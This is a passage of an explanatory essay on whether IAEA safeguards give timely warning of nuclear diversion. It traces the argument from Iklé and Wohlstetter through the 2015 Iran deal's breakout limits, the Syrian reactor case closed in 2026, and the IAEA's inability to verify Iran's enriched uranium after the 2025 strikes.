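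The prospects are better for low enriched uranium. If the state needs 12 months to make the weapon parts, and resolution takes two months, the Board's decision a month and a half, and the response three months, inspectors would have to detect the diversion within five and a half months. That is less than half the one-year goal, but it is feasible with more frequent visits. If the state needs only three months, the response would be too late even if inspectors detected the diversion on the first day. For separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, no realistic inspection schedule would be enough, because the Board may take longer just to meet than the state takes to make the parts.

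The condition is strict in some respects. It relies on conversion times that assume a fully prepared state and leave out assembly of the weapon. Governments can also overlap the steps, drafting sanctions or moving forces while inspectors are still asking questions. And safeguards could deter a state without meeting the condition.

In another respect, the condition is too generous, because it counts time only from the moment of diversion. A state can do much of the work lawfully before then, by enriching uranium or separating plutonium under inspection. The more of this work it has done, the less time remains once it breaks the rules.

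### What follows detection

In 1961, before the IAEA had made its first field inspection, the American strategist Fred Iklé asked about the last term in the condition. In his *Foreign Affairs* article "After Detection—What?", he complained that the debate on arms control dealt almost entirely with how to detect violations. He argued that a government tempted to cheat would also consider how the other side would respond. If it expected little more than protests, even certain detection might not deter it.

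Iklé thought a weak response to a violation was quite likely. The evidence might be ambiguous, particularly if the violator tried to keep it that way. Leaders who had staked their reputations on a treaty might not want to admit it had failed, and voters might not want to pay for new weapons or risk a war. He concluded that before signing a treaty, a country should plan its response to violations and make sure it keeps the military means to carry out that response.

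The IAEA can't supply this response. *IAEA and International Safeguards*, a 1977 paper, states that the agency has no police powers and cannot prevent a diversion. It can only inform governments that have such means, and Iklé worried about whether they would use them.

In the 1970s another American strategist, Albert Wohlstetter, argued that even prompt detection could come too late. He led a study for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which Iklé by then directed, and published a well-known version of its argument in 1976 as "Spreading the Bomb Without Quite Breaking the Rules". Under the NPT, a state may separate plutonium for civilian use and store it under safeguards. Inspectors could visit the store regularly and truthfully report that nothing was missing. If the state then seized the plutonium, it would be days or weeks from a bomb, because it had already completed the slow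 part of the work without breaking any rules.

Wohlstetter concluded that safeguards are useful only where they provide timely warning, meaning early enough for other governments to act. Better inspections can't provide this for a stock of separated plutonium, so the remedy is to keep states from having one. A violator would then have to start from an earlier stage. He wanted to lengthen the conversion time because he saw little prospect of shortening the other intervals in the condition enough.

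Congress put timely warning into law in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. Countries that had bought American nuclear fuel often needed US consent to reprocess it. Under the Act, officials may consent only if they judge that reprocessing will not significantly increase the risk of proliferation. In judging this, they must give "foremost consideration" to whether the United States would have timely warning of a diversion, well before the other state could turn the material into a nuclear explosive.

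That wording left room for dispute. Leonard Weiss, the Senate aide who was the Act's main drafter, maintained that timely warning was a technical test that depended only on whether the time from diversion to bomb was long enough. Officials in the Reagan administration also counted political factors, such as a country's record and its alliances. They reasoned that an open society allied with the United States would probably show signs of a change of course long before it diverted anything. In 1988 the United States gave Japan advance consent to reprocess American-origin fuel for 30 years.

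The political reading is a reasonable way to estimate risk, since Japan was clearly less likely to build a bomb than many other countries. But it changes what the test measures. Conversion time is the same for a friendly government as for a hostile one, and the plutonium would still be there if a friendly government fell. On the technical reading, probably no plant that separates plutonium could pass.

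Israel's 1981 attack on Osirak, an Iraqi research reactor, made this issue more urgent. *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years* (1997) reports that people then asked whether safeguards would have revealed any misuse of the reactor in time for corrective action. A government that doubts it will get timely warning has a reason to attack early, on weaker evidence than inspectors might later provide.

### A year's margin in the 2015 Iran deal

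The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers applied Wohlstetter's reasoning to uranium enrichment. The American negotiators planned around breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb after deciding to do so. Before the deal, the US government estimated this at two to three months, and it wanted at least a year. Breakout time ends when the material is ready. Converting it into metal parts would take another one to three weeks by the IAEA's estimates, and probably longer in practice.

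To reach a year, the negotiators limited what Iran could start with. Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. It agreed to enrich with no more than 5,060 of them, all of its oldest type, for ten years. For 15 years it would enrich to no more than 3.67 percent and keep no more than 300 kg of low enriched uranium, weighed as uranium hexafluoride, the compound centrifuges process.

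A rough calculation shows why Iran would need about a year under these limits. Engineers measure enrichment work in separative work units. According to Miller's figures in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, a plant with a capacity of 5,000 units a year can make 25 kg of 90 percent enriched uranium in that time. One significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235, the amount in about 28 kg of 90 percent enriched uranium, so producing it takes about 5,600 units. Starting with the permitted 300 kg would save nearly a fifth of the work, leaving about 4,600 units. If each of the 5,060 centrifuges does about 0.9 units a year, together they do about 4,550, so Iran would need roughly 12 months.

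The deal allowed inspectors to visit the enrichment plant at Natanz every day, so they could probably have detected an open breakout there within days. Suppose detection took a week, resolution two months and the Board's decision a month and a half. With a breakout time of one year, more than eight months would be left for a response. With a breakout time of two months, Iran would have had its weapon-grade uranium before the Board voted.

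Critics disputed the estimate. Alan Kuperman, whose criticism of safeguards at reprocessing plants appears above, argued in 2015 that the real breakout time under the deal would be about three months. Iran could keep its other 14,000 or so centrifuges in storage, and he saw no reason why it would leave them there if it were rushing to build a bomb. If the stored machines started immediately, all 19,000 centrifuges would do the same work in a little over three months, close to his figure. Defenders replied that Iran would need months to reinstall the stored machines, and that the IAEA was monitoring the store and would be alerted as soon as one was removed. The true figure probably lay between the two estimates, depending on how fast Iran's technicians could work.

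Other critics thought that breakout time measured the wrong danger, because a government that expected inspectors at Natanz every day would be more likely to build a secret plant elsewhere. The deal's defenders pointed to its additional inspections, which covered uranium mines and centrifuge workshops, and to its deadline for disputes over access. These measures made a secret program harder, since Iran would have had to hide a whole supply chain as well as a plant. But nobody could say how many months of warning they would give, because the count would start only when someone found the plant.

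Defenders had no comparable answer to the objection that the limits would expire. President Barack Obama acknowledged in an April 2015 radio interview that breakout time might shrink almost to zero by the thirteenth to fifteenth year, when Iran could be running advanced centrifuges. Supporters argued that ten years or more of long breakout time was better than none, and that other governments could still use sanctions or force afterward. The long breakout time didn't last ten years. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the deal's limits the following year.

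## Syria: from a destroyed building in 2007 to a closed file in 2026

Critics of the 2015 Iran deal worried about plants that inspectors did not know existed. Syria had already spent six years building one without the IAEA's knowledge. Israel bombed it in 2007, and the agency took another 19 years to close the case.

### A secret reactor and a cleared site

*Syria's Nuclear Transgressions* (Hibbs, 2011) reports that Syria began the building in 2001 near Deir ez-Zor, in the east of the country, and had virtually finished it by 2007. It was a gas-cooled reactor with a graphite core that let it run on natural uranium, so Syria did not need an enrichment plant. The IAEA later found that it resembled North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon and could produce at least 25 megawatts of heat.

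A reactor of this kind makes a little under one gram of plutonium for each megawatt of heat it produces for a day. Running at 25 megawatts for 300 days a year, it would make between 6 and 7 kg annually, which is nearly one significant quantity of plutonium. Syria had a comprehensive safeguards agreement and should have given the IAEA the design before starting construction.

Israel destroyed the building on 6 September 2007. Israel and the United States had collected most of the intelligence about it, but neither had told the IAEA. Hibbs, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says the two governments feared the agency would raise the matter with Syria, which might then declare the reactor to prevent an attack.

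They also stayed silent after the strike. The United States first briefed the IAEA in April 2008, as Crail reported in *IAEA Sends Syria Nuclear Case to UN*. Within seven weeks of the bombing, about six months before that briefing, Syria had removed much of the equipment, demolished what was left of the building and buried the remains.

### One visit, and the uranium particles

Inspectors reached the site on 23 June 2008. Syria told them the building had been a military installation connected with missiles. The inspectors took samples from the surroundings, in which laboratories found graphite, stainless steel and many particles of chemically processed natural uranium. Syria had not declared any natural uranium to the IAEA.

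Syria said the particles came from the Israeli missiles. The IAEA thought this improbable because of the particles' shape and how they were spread over the site. Another weakness is that weapons containing uranium normally use depleted uranium, and these particles were natural uranium. The IAEA Director General's February 2010 report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic*, noted that information from Israel might help to clear this up, but Israel had not provided any.

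The IAEA asked for building records, access to the debris and salvaged equipment, and visits to three other sites it suspected were linked to the reactor. Syria refused it all, arguing that the sites were military and not nuclear, so it had no duty to tell the IAEA more. The IAEA replied that a comprehensive agreement has no exemption for military sites, and offered to arrange visits so as to protect military secrets.

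Syria also said that it had disposed of the debris, and that inspectors had asked to see it more than a year after the strike. This excuse was weak because Syria had cleared the site within weeks, but the late American briefing made it easier to use.

Syria handled a smaller problem differently. In 2008 and 2009 inspectors found unexplained uranium particles at a small research reactor that Syria had declared. Syria offered two explanations, but further samples supported neither. In November 2009 Syria admitted to unreported experiments with tens of grams of a uranium compound, made from material produced at a plant in Homs. Inspectors visited Homs on 1 April 2011. By 24 May the IAEA had found the new account consistent with its samples and returned the matter to routine inspection.

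### What the 2011 finding rested on

Yukiya Amano, who became Director General in late 2009, gave Syria about a year to clear up the questions about Deir ez-Zor. Meanwhile his staff gathered evidence that did not depend on Syria's cooperation. They set it out on 24 May 2011 in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011), and concluded that the building was "very likely a nuclear reactor". The main evidence was as follows:

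- **The building.** Commercial satellite images from 2001 to 2007 gave dimensions close to those of the Yongbyon reactor. Images that two governments supplied, taken soon after the strike, showed a large central hall, a cylindrical radiation shield and a pond for spent fuel. The IAEA bought a radar image of its own, which was consistent with them.
- **The water supply.** The pumps could carry away 25 megawatts of heat, and pipes ran from the river to the building and back. Syria said the pumps served a civilian water treatment plant about 5 km away, but it connected them to that plant only after the bombing.
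- **The samples.** The uranium particles from June 2008 pointed to nuclear work at the site. The steel was of types suitable for a reactor, though they have other uses too.
- **Syria's own account.** The shape of the building, its openings and its water supply did not suit the assembly, storage or launching of missiles.

The IAEA could not judge what the three other places were for. It also could not explain why Syria's atomic energy commission had bought large quantities of barite, a mineral that makes concrete a better radiation shield. Syria said the barite was for hospital treatment rooms, but the shipping papers listed its purpose as acid filtration. The commission stopped the deliveries after the strike.

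None of this evidence came from a visit after June 2008, apart from what inspectors learned about the research reactor. The agency relied on a principle from the early years of safeguards that inspectors must draw reasonable inferences from all the information they have. Each item would be weak alone, but it is hard to think of another kind of building that would explain all of them.

On 9 June 2011 the Board found Syria in non-compliance for building an undeclared reactor and withholding its design. The finding was narrow and did not depend on any diversion of material.

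### The objections

Of the Board's 35 members, 17 voted for the resolution, six voted against it, 11 abstained and one was absent. China and Russia voted against it. *Problems Facing Syria's Referral to the UN Security Council* (Hibbs, 2011) lists several reasons for the weak support.

Some governments thought that "very likely" was too uncertain a basis for a referral to the Security Council. They also disliked the agency's use of intelligence from other countries. This was a sensible concern, because eight years earlier the United States had gone to war with Iraq on the strength of claims about nuclear weapons that turned out to be false. But the IAEA had checked the American material against its own images and samples. In *The IAEA and Syria* (2011), Hibbs adds that the agency had told the doubters its safeguards experts were virtually certain, and that cautious lawyers had attached the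 words "very likely". The discoveries of 2026 supported the experts' conclusion.

Russia argued that a site that no longer existed could not threaten international peace. That was a fair point about the reactor, but Russia overlooked the fuel. A nearly finished reactor must have fuel coming from somewhere, and the IAEA had already written that the particles increased its concern about undeclared nuclear material in Syria.

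Other critics thought the IAEA should first have asked for a special inspection, which its agreement with Syria allowed. Olli Heinonen, who led the investigation until August 2010, called this a logical step. Bruno Pellaud, one of his predecessors as head of safeguards, told Crail that a Syrian refusal would have given the referral much more substance. Amano considered the political risk of a refusal too great. The IAEA had used the procedure only twice: in Romania in 1992, at the government's request, and in North Korea in 1993, where the government's refusal set off an international crisis.

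This criticism is convincing. The IAEA could have asked for the inspection in 2008 or 2009, and a refusal would have been a clear breach that didn't have to be inferred from pipes and photographs. Asking might not have changed the outcome, though. Russia and China could veto any Security Council measure, and the Council never imposed sanctions over the reactor.

### How the case ended

The investigation hardly moved for about 13 years after the finding. Then, in 2024, while Bashar al-Assad was still president, inspectors took samples at the three places they had asked to see in 2008, according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025). At one of them, they found many more particles of processed natural uranium.

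Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. In early June 2025 Rafael Grossi, by then the Director General, met the new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, who agreed to give inspectors unrestricted access (Kroepke 2025, *IAEA Gains Access to Former Syrian Nuclear Sites*). Grossi reported the uranium particles to member states that September. According to Report.az's *IAEA finds uranium traces in Syria linked to site bombed by Israel*, the new authorities could not explain the particles but let inspectors take more samples.

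Israel and the United States knew more than the inspectors did. In *Scoop* (2026), Axios reported that Israel had been watching a place it called Site 99, where Israeli officials said the Assad government had stored material from the reactor project. Israel bombed the entrances soon after Assad fell, to keep people out. Israeli and American officials then discussed the site for more than a year before the Americans raised it with the new Syrian government, whose officials said they had not known it held nuclear material. The Americans brought in the IAEA in the summer of 2026, after Israel detected movement near the site and suspected that Syria was trying to reach the material.

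On 17 July 2026 Syria wrote to the IAEA to declare a site with nuclear material, probably the same one, and invited inspectors to visit. Grossi and his team went there in mid-August. According to Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026), they saw several tons of natural uranium metal at a location outside Damascus and large quantities of graphite at another. At Deir ez-Zor, excavation uncovered cooling equipment of the kind a reactor needs.

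The IAEA sent its results to member states on 1 September. Inspectors had confirmed about 73 t of natural uranium metal, including 55 t in fuel rods, according to *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (Murphy, 2026). The rest was scrap and waste. Syria had made the fuel at a plant it never declared. One of the three related places had been meant partly for reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used fuel, according to *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (Associated Press, 2026). Although Syria had also nearly finished the reactor, Grossi declined to call this a weapons program. He said the reactor was well suited to producing bomb material but the former government's intentions "cannot be judged", according to *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says* (Murphy, 2026).

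On 9 September the Board adopted without objection a resolution from Egypt, Jordan, Morocco and Saudi Arabia that ended the provisions of 2011. *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities* (Murphy, 2026) reports that under the resolution Syria was no longer in non-compliance.

The Board closed the file before inspectors had finished their work. On 1 September they were still waiting for sample results from two more locations (Zappei 2026, *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'*), and the excavation was unfinished. In *Syria* (2026), Farrey, speaking for the United Kingdom, supported the resolution but asked for further updates on the uranium's origin. She also hoped that Syria would adopt an additional protocol, which it still lacked. The Board had settled only that Syria had now reported the uranium and the plants, and that the IAEA had the uranium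 under surveillance.

### Measuring the delays

The strike is the easiest starting point for measuring the case, because it made the building public:

| Event | Date | Time since the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Syria finishes clearing the site | End of October 2007 | 7 weeks |
| First US briefing to the IAEA | April 2008 | 7 months |
| First inspection | 23 June 2008 | 9½ months |
| "Very likely" assessment | 24 May 2011 | 3 years 8½ months |
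| Non-compliance finding | 9 June 2011 | 3 years 9 months |
| Syria declares the stored uranium | 17 July 2026 | 18 years 10 months |
| The Board closes the file | 9 September 2026 | 19 years |

The IAEA had already failed to detect the reactor by the time of the strike. It learned of the reactor only when the United States briefed it, about seven years after construction began. The Board took a little over three years from the briefing to make its finding, and another 15 years and three months to close the file. Israel responded before any of these steps, destroying the reactor nine and a half months before inspectors first saw the site.

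The uranium was a large amount by the IAEA's measure. One significant quantity is 10 t, so the 73 t amounts to 7.3 significant quantities, and the fuel rods alone to 5.5. The reactor was almost ready for fuel when Israel bombed it, so most of the uranium was likely already in Syria. If so, it went unmonitored for about 19 years.

The one-year detection goal for natural uranium did not apply during these nineteen years, because Syria had never declared the stock. The uranium was also less dangerous than the figure of 7.3 significant quantities suggests, because it was indirect-use material and Syria no longer had a suitable reactor for turning it into plutonium.

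### Where the time went

Because other governments stayed silent for seven months after the strike, the IAEA lost that time and most of the physical evidence. It is harder to say whether Israel and the United States were wrong to keep quiet before the strike. If Syria had declared the reactor, it could have run it under inspection and built up a stock of plutonium in spent fuel, as the safeguards rules allow. Israeli and US secrecy made it easier to stop the reactor, but it left the IAEA to investigate a destroyed site.

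Israel's and the United States' silence about Site 99 is harder to defend. In June 2025 Syria's government, which wanted the case closed, promised the IAEA unrestricted access, but apparently neither the inspectors nor Syrian officials knew where to look. If Israel and the United States had shared what they knew at that point, Syria might have declared the uranium up to a year earlier.

Inspectors waited far longer for access that Syria refused. They asked to see the three related places in June 2008 and did not take samples there until 2024, about 16 years later. Syria was responsible for the refusals, but other governments did little to penalize it. Hibbs writes that the United States and European countries hoped to draw Syria away from its alliance with Iran, while Israel was trying to negotiate with Assad. Many governments also saw no urgency once the reactor was gone. Some of the three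 years before the finding therefore came from these governments' choice not to press Syria.

The delay ended mainly because the government changed. The sampling in 2024 shows that Assad had begun to cooperate a little, but his government never admitted to the reactor or declared the fuel. After Syria's letter of July 2026, the IAEA took 46 days to verify the uranium and report that it had resolved its questions, and the Board closed the file eight days later. The research reactor case had moved about as quickly once Syria cooperated, with 53 days between the visit to Homs and the agency's conclusion. In both cases the technical work took less than two months once inspectors could go to the right place and the state was willing to explain what they found.

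## Iran: three investigations and a stock of uranium no one can check

Syria had never declared its uranium, so inspectors had no stock to check. In Iran the IAEA has faced problems with both undeclared and declared material. It investigated undeclared nuclear work after 2002 and again from 2018. Since June 2025 it has also been unable to check highly enriched uranium that Iran had declared and inspectors had regularly measured. The times in brackets run from the first public sign of each problem:

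| What the IAEA was checking | First public sign | Non-compliance finding | Report to the Security Council | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared enrichment and related work | 14 August 2002 | 24 September 2005 (3 years 1 month) | 4 February 2006 (3 years 6 months) | Mostly settled by early 2008 |
| Uranium traces at undeclared sites | 27 September 2018 | 12 June 2025 (6 years 8½ months) | 9 September 2026 (7 years 11 months) | Open |
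| Declared highly enriched uranium | 13 June 2025 | No separate finding | 9 September 2026, with the uranium traces (1 year 3 months) | Open |

### Secret enrichment work, 2002–2006

On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, announced that Iran was secretly building nuclear plants at Natanz and Arak. The Natanz plant turned out to be for enriching uranium with centrifuges. Inspectors first saw it in February 2003, six months after the announcement.

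Building Natanz in secret did not necessarily break Iran's agreement. Under the rule that applied at the time, Iran did not have to describe a new plant to the IAEA until 180 days before bringing nuclear material into it. The clear breaches were in earlier work elsewhere. In June 2003 the IAEA reported that Iran had imported about 1.8 t of uranium compounds in 1991 without declaring them. Iran kept inspectors from taking samples at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran, until August, and by then it had rebuilt part of the interior. The samples still contained enriched uranium, and in October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with uranium.

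The IAEA set all this out on 10 November 2003, 15 months after the announcement. It also listed laser enrichment experiments and the separation of a small amount of plutonium, but said it had so far found no evidence of a link to a weapons program. The Board waited another 22 months before it declared these failures non-compliance. It cited the November 2003 report in its finding, so it had had the grounds for that finding throughout those 22 months.

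Diplomacy took up most of the wait. Iran had agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment, and the three governments did not want to endanger the talks. In August 2005 Iran restarted a plant that prepares uranium for enrichment, and the Board voted the following month. It reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006. The Council then demanded that Iran halt some of its nuclear work, and imposed a series of sanctions when Iran refused (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). The first sanctions came in December 2006, four years and four months after the announcement.

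The most alarming evidence of 2003 was particles of highly enriched uranium from Natanz and Kalaye Electric, which suggested that Iran had already made material fit for a bomb. Iran said the particles came from contaminated equipment it had bought abroad. Inspectors compared them with samples from Pakistani centrifuge parts, and by September 2005 the results mostly supported Iran's explanation. If the Board had relied on the particles in 2003, it would probably have wrongly accused Iran of making highly enriched uranium.

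Other questions remained open after the referral. Iran and the IAEA agreed in August 2007 on a plan to resolve them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran’s Nuclear Program*. By February 2008 they had settled most of the questions, but not the allegations that Iran had studied how to build a weapon.

Those allegations led to a separate inquiry. The IAEA published its evidence in November 2011, and Yukiya Amano delivered a final assessment in December 2015. He concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort to study nuclear explosives before the end of 2003 and had continued some of the work afterward. He found no credible sign of such work after 2009. The Board closed the matter later that month, about four years and one month after the 2011 report.

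### Uranium traces, 2018–2026

On 27 September 2018 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the UN General Assembly that Iran was hiding nuclear equipment and material in a warehouse at Turquzabad, near Tehran. Inspectors took samples there early in 2019. The IAEA (2025) says it sent Iran questions in 2019 about possible undeclared material and activities, along with the information behind them. Inspectors visited two more sites, Varamin and Marivan, in 2020. They found particles of man-made uranium at all three sites. Iran had already cleared a fourth site, Lavisan-Shian, so thoroughly that inspectors would have learned little from a visit.

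By the end of 2020, the IAEA had good evidence of undeclared uranium at three places. It spent the next four and a half years trying to learn where the uranium had come from and where it had gone. On 9 June 2025, the IAEA (2025) told its Board that Iran had repeatedly either not answered its questions or given answers that were not technically credible, and had tried to sanitize the sites.

The Board did not set a deadline until November 2024, when it asked the Director General for a comprehensive assessment by spring 2025. The IAEA delivered it on 31 May. It concluded that the three sites, and possibly others, had belonged to a structured nuclear program that Iran ran in secret until the early 2000s, and that some of the work had used undeclared material. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report*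 (2025), this was the first time the agency had directly connected all four sites with the missing material. The agency could not tell whether that material was still outside safeguards.

The program under investigation had therefore ended about 20 years earlier, which helps explain why governments tolerated such a slow inquiry. But uranium lasts almost indefinitely, so the missing material could still be useful to Iran.

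Iran rejected the assessment, arguing in its *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General* (2025) that there is no evidence of diversion to military purposes and no credible evidence that the open questions carry any proliferation risk. Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, added in *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors* (2025) that the Board had closed all past issues in 2015. The 2015 assessment did cover some of the same years, but inspectors found the particles only in 2019 and 2020, so it cannot have explained them. And a lack of evidence for diversion does not answer the charge that Iran failed to declare material and to cooperate.

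The Board made its non-compliance finding on 12 June 2025, 12 days after the assessment. It was much slower to report the finding to the Security Council. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, lists the times the Board deferred the report: June, September and November 2025, and March and June 2026. The four governments say the Board deferred each time to give Iran another chance to cooperate.

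On 9 September 2026, the day it closed the Syrian file, the Board finally voted to report Iran to the UN Security Council. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) gives the vote as 23 to 3, with eight abstentions. China, Russia and Niger voted against, and one member could not vote because it was behind on its payments.

The Board thus took almost 15 months to go from finding to report, compared with a little over four in 2005–06. The four governments admitted that the Board's patience had not made Iran more cooperative. Reporting Iran sooner might not have done so either. ABC News notes that new sanctions are unlikely because Russia and China can veto them. The UN sanctions that the 2015 deal had suspended were already back in force by the end of September 2025.

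### The uranium that inspectors had already measured

Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent is a clearer test of the IAEA's timetable, because inspectors did not have to find a secret site or interpret a few particles of dust. Iran had declared the material, inspectors had measured it, and they knew where it was before the war. The one-month detection goal was written for this kind of material.

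EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) points out that the usual figure for the stock, 440.9 kg, is the IAEA's estimate for 13 June 2025, the day Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites. Press reports often treat it as the current amount. The agency's last quarterly figure before the bombing was 408.6 kg, for 17 May, so the estimate adds about 32 kg for the last four weeks of production.

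The figure converts into significant quantities in two steps:

1. Uranium enriched to 60 percent is 60 percent uranium-235, so the stock contained 440.9 × 0.60 = 264.5 kg of uranium-235.
2. At 25 kg of uranium-235 each, that makes 264.5 ÷ 25 = 10.6 significant quantities.

The true number may be slightly lower, because the IAEA describes the uranium as enriched "up to" 60 percent. Rafael Grossi has said the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs, according to Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). If Iran enriched all of it to 90 percent and left waste containing 10 percent uranium-235, it would get 276 kg of weapon-grade uranium, or 9.9 significant quantities. At the Natural Resources Defense Council's stricter value of about 3 kg per significant quantity, the original stock would amount to 88.

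Iran has already done nearly all the enrichment work. Making one significant quantity of weapon-grade uranium from the 60 percent stock, with the same 10 percent waste, takes about 75 separative work units, compared with about 5,600 from natural uranium. A plant with 1,000 of Iran's oldest centrifuges could do the remaining enrichment in a month, and converting the uranium to metal parts would add one to three weeks.

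It is hard to judge whether Iran has such a plant. In June 2022 Iran removed the cameras and other equipment that the agency had used to monitor the 2015 deal. The IAEA (2025) says that it has permanently lost track of how many centrifuges and centrifuge parts Iran has made. So inspectors lacked a full count of the centrifuges even while they could still check the uranium.

### Seventeen missed checks

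Under IAEA guidelines, inspectors should normally verify such material every month, Newsday reports. In the 540 days from 13 June 2025 to 5 December 2026, 17 checks came due and inspectors made none of them.

The agency's language grew stronger at first. Grossi (2025), in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*, told the Board on 8 September 2025 that inspectors had not had access for almost three months. He said verification was "overdue" by the agency's standard practice. By 19 November the gap had reached five months, and the IAEA (2025) called verification "long overdue". In March 2026, after more than eight months, the IAEA (2026) again called it "long overdue". It added that it could give no assurance that Iran had not diverted material from the bombed sites.

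In June 2026 the IAEA told its Board that it had lost "continuity of knowledge" of Iran's enriched uranium. Inspectors keep this continuity with seals, cameras and records, which let them trust an old measurement without repeating it. Once it is lost, they have to find the uranium and measure it again. The agency could not state the "current size, composition or whereabouts" of the stock, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify*.

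None of these warnings led to a check, and the rules set no automatic penalty for a missed one. The verification was overdue in July 2025, after one missed visit. After 17 missed visits, the IAEA could only describe the problem more urgently.

The agency knew on the first day that it could no longer check the uranium, so in one sense detection was immediate. But it cannot detect a diversion. If Iran had moved 42 kg of the stock, enough for one significant quantity, inspectors could not have noticed that less than a tenth was missing. Moving it would not have been difficult, because even the entire stock, in the chemical form that centrifuges use, weighs about 650 kg without its containers, and a single truck could carry it.

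There is also no evidence that Iran has built a weapon, and Grossi has said that a large stock does not mean it has. The uranium may still be in the tunnels where Iran stored it, or under rubble. At a Security Council meeting in October 2026, Grossi reported no evidence that Iran had repaired the damaged sites, according to Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026). Satellite images can support that statement, but they cannot show whether someone has opened a container underground.

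The case shows clearly that the material went unchecked, but less clearly who caused the delay. Israel and the United States bombed the sites, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety by the end of June 2025. Inspectors could not have kept to any monthly schedule during those weeks. It is harder to say who was responsible for the delay after the fighting stopped.

### How access narrowed

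On 25 June 2025, the day after the 12-day war ended, Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. The president approved it on 2 July. Grossi replied that a national law could not change the agency's rights under the safeguards agreement, but that he would take Iran's security concerns into account. Technical talks began on 11 August. On 9 September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on inspection procedures.

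The Cairo agreement partly worked. By 19 November, as the IAEA acknowledged, Iran had let inspectors into almost all the facilities that had not been bombed. But Iran had not let them into any of the bombed ones or sent the required written report on those sites and their uranium.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. The IAEA stopped all inspections there because of the fighting. It did not resume inspections until the start of June, when it visited the Bushehr nuclear power plant, which runs on low enriched uranium from Russia.

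Later that month, diplomacy seemed as if it might reopen the enrichment sites to inspectors. ABC News' *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's sites* (2026) describes such visits as a key part of an interim deal between the United States and Iran to end the war. But The Express Tribune's *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026) also reports that Iran's deputy foreign minister had denied any plans to grant access. The visits did not take place, and over the summer inspectors could not visit even Bushehr. Fighting flared up again in early September.

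Inspectors returned to Bushehr on 12–15 September, days after the Board voted to report Iran. On 27 October, Grossi told the Security Council that Iran should grant immediate access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Iran still had not agreed when the Board met in November.

### The Isfahan enrichment plant

On 12 June 2025, the day of the Board's finding, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan to the IAEA. Inspectors planned to visit the next day but cancelled when the bombing began. Seventeen months later the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats told Reuters they believed it was inside a tunnel network at Isfahan, though one senior diplomat said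 its location was still unknown.

Iran also kept highly enriched uranium in those tunnels. In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance. It also asked to examine the new plant's design and to make the visit it had canceled. If the plant is in the tunnels and has working centrifuges, Iran could enrich the uranium to weapon grade without taking it outside, where satellites could see it. The plant may just as well be an empty hall or a ruin. The agency has no way to tell, and in its November report it expressed "increasing concern".

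Iran was able to keep the plant secret for so long partly because in 2021 it stopped applying a rule called modified Code 3.1. Under this rule, a state must tell the IAEA about a new nuclear facility as soon as it decides to build one. Iran had accepted the rule in 2003, after the discovery of Natanz. The IAEA says that Iran had no right to abandon the rule unilaterally, and that doing so greatly reduced the agency's ability to check Iran's program. If Iran had kept applying the rule, inspectors could have known the plant's location before the war and perhaps seen it under construction.

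### Iran's case

Iran argues that ordinary inspections are impossible while other countries are attacking or threatening it. In his November 2025 speech, Najafi pointed out that nobody had ever attacked safeguarded facilities containing nuclear material on this scale, so there was no precedent for inspecting them afterward. The damaged sites were probably contaminated inside, and it was not safe to send in Iran's own technicians, let alone foreign inspectors. He also reminded the Board that the IAEA had chosen to withdraw its inspectors, and that Iran had since let them return to every site that was not attacked.

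Iran wrote in a letter of 2 February 2026, which the IAEA quotes, that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The next attack came 26 days later, so the threat was real.

Another argument is that inspectors' reports on where the uranium is could help the United States choose targets. Iran Daily, an Iranian government newspaper, printed a version of this argument in December 2025. It said that if inspectors visited the sites in wartime, the IAEA would pass what it learned to its Board, which includes the United States, and the information would spread from there. The article also recalls that when governments negotiated the model agreement in 1970, Australia asked whether one provision covered war. An official answered that it formally did not, but that in practice there was no other way to read it. That exchange suggests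 a gap in the text, though it does not establish a right to suspend inspections.

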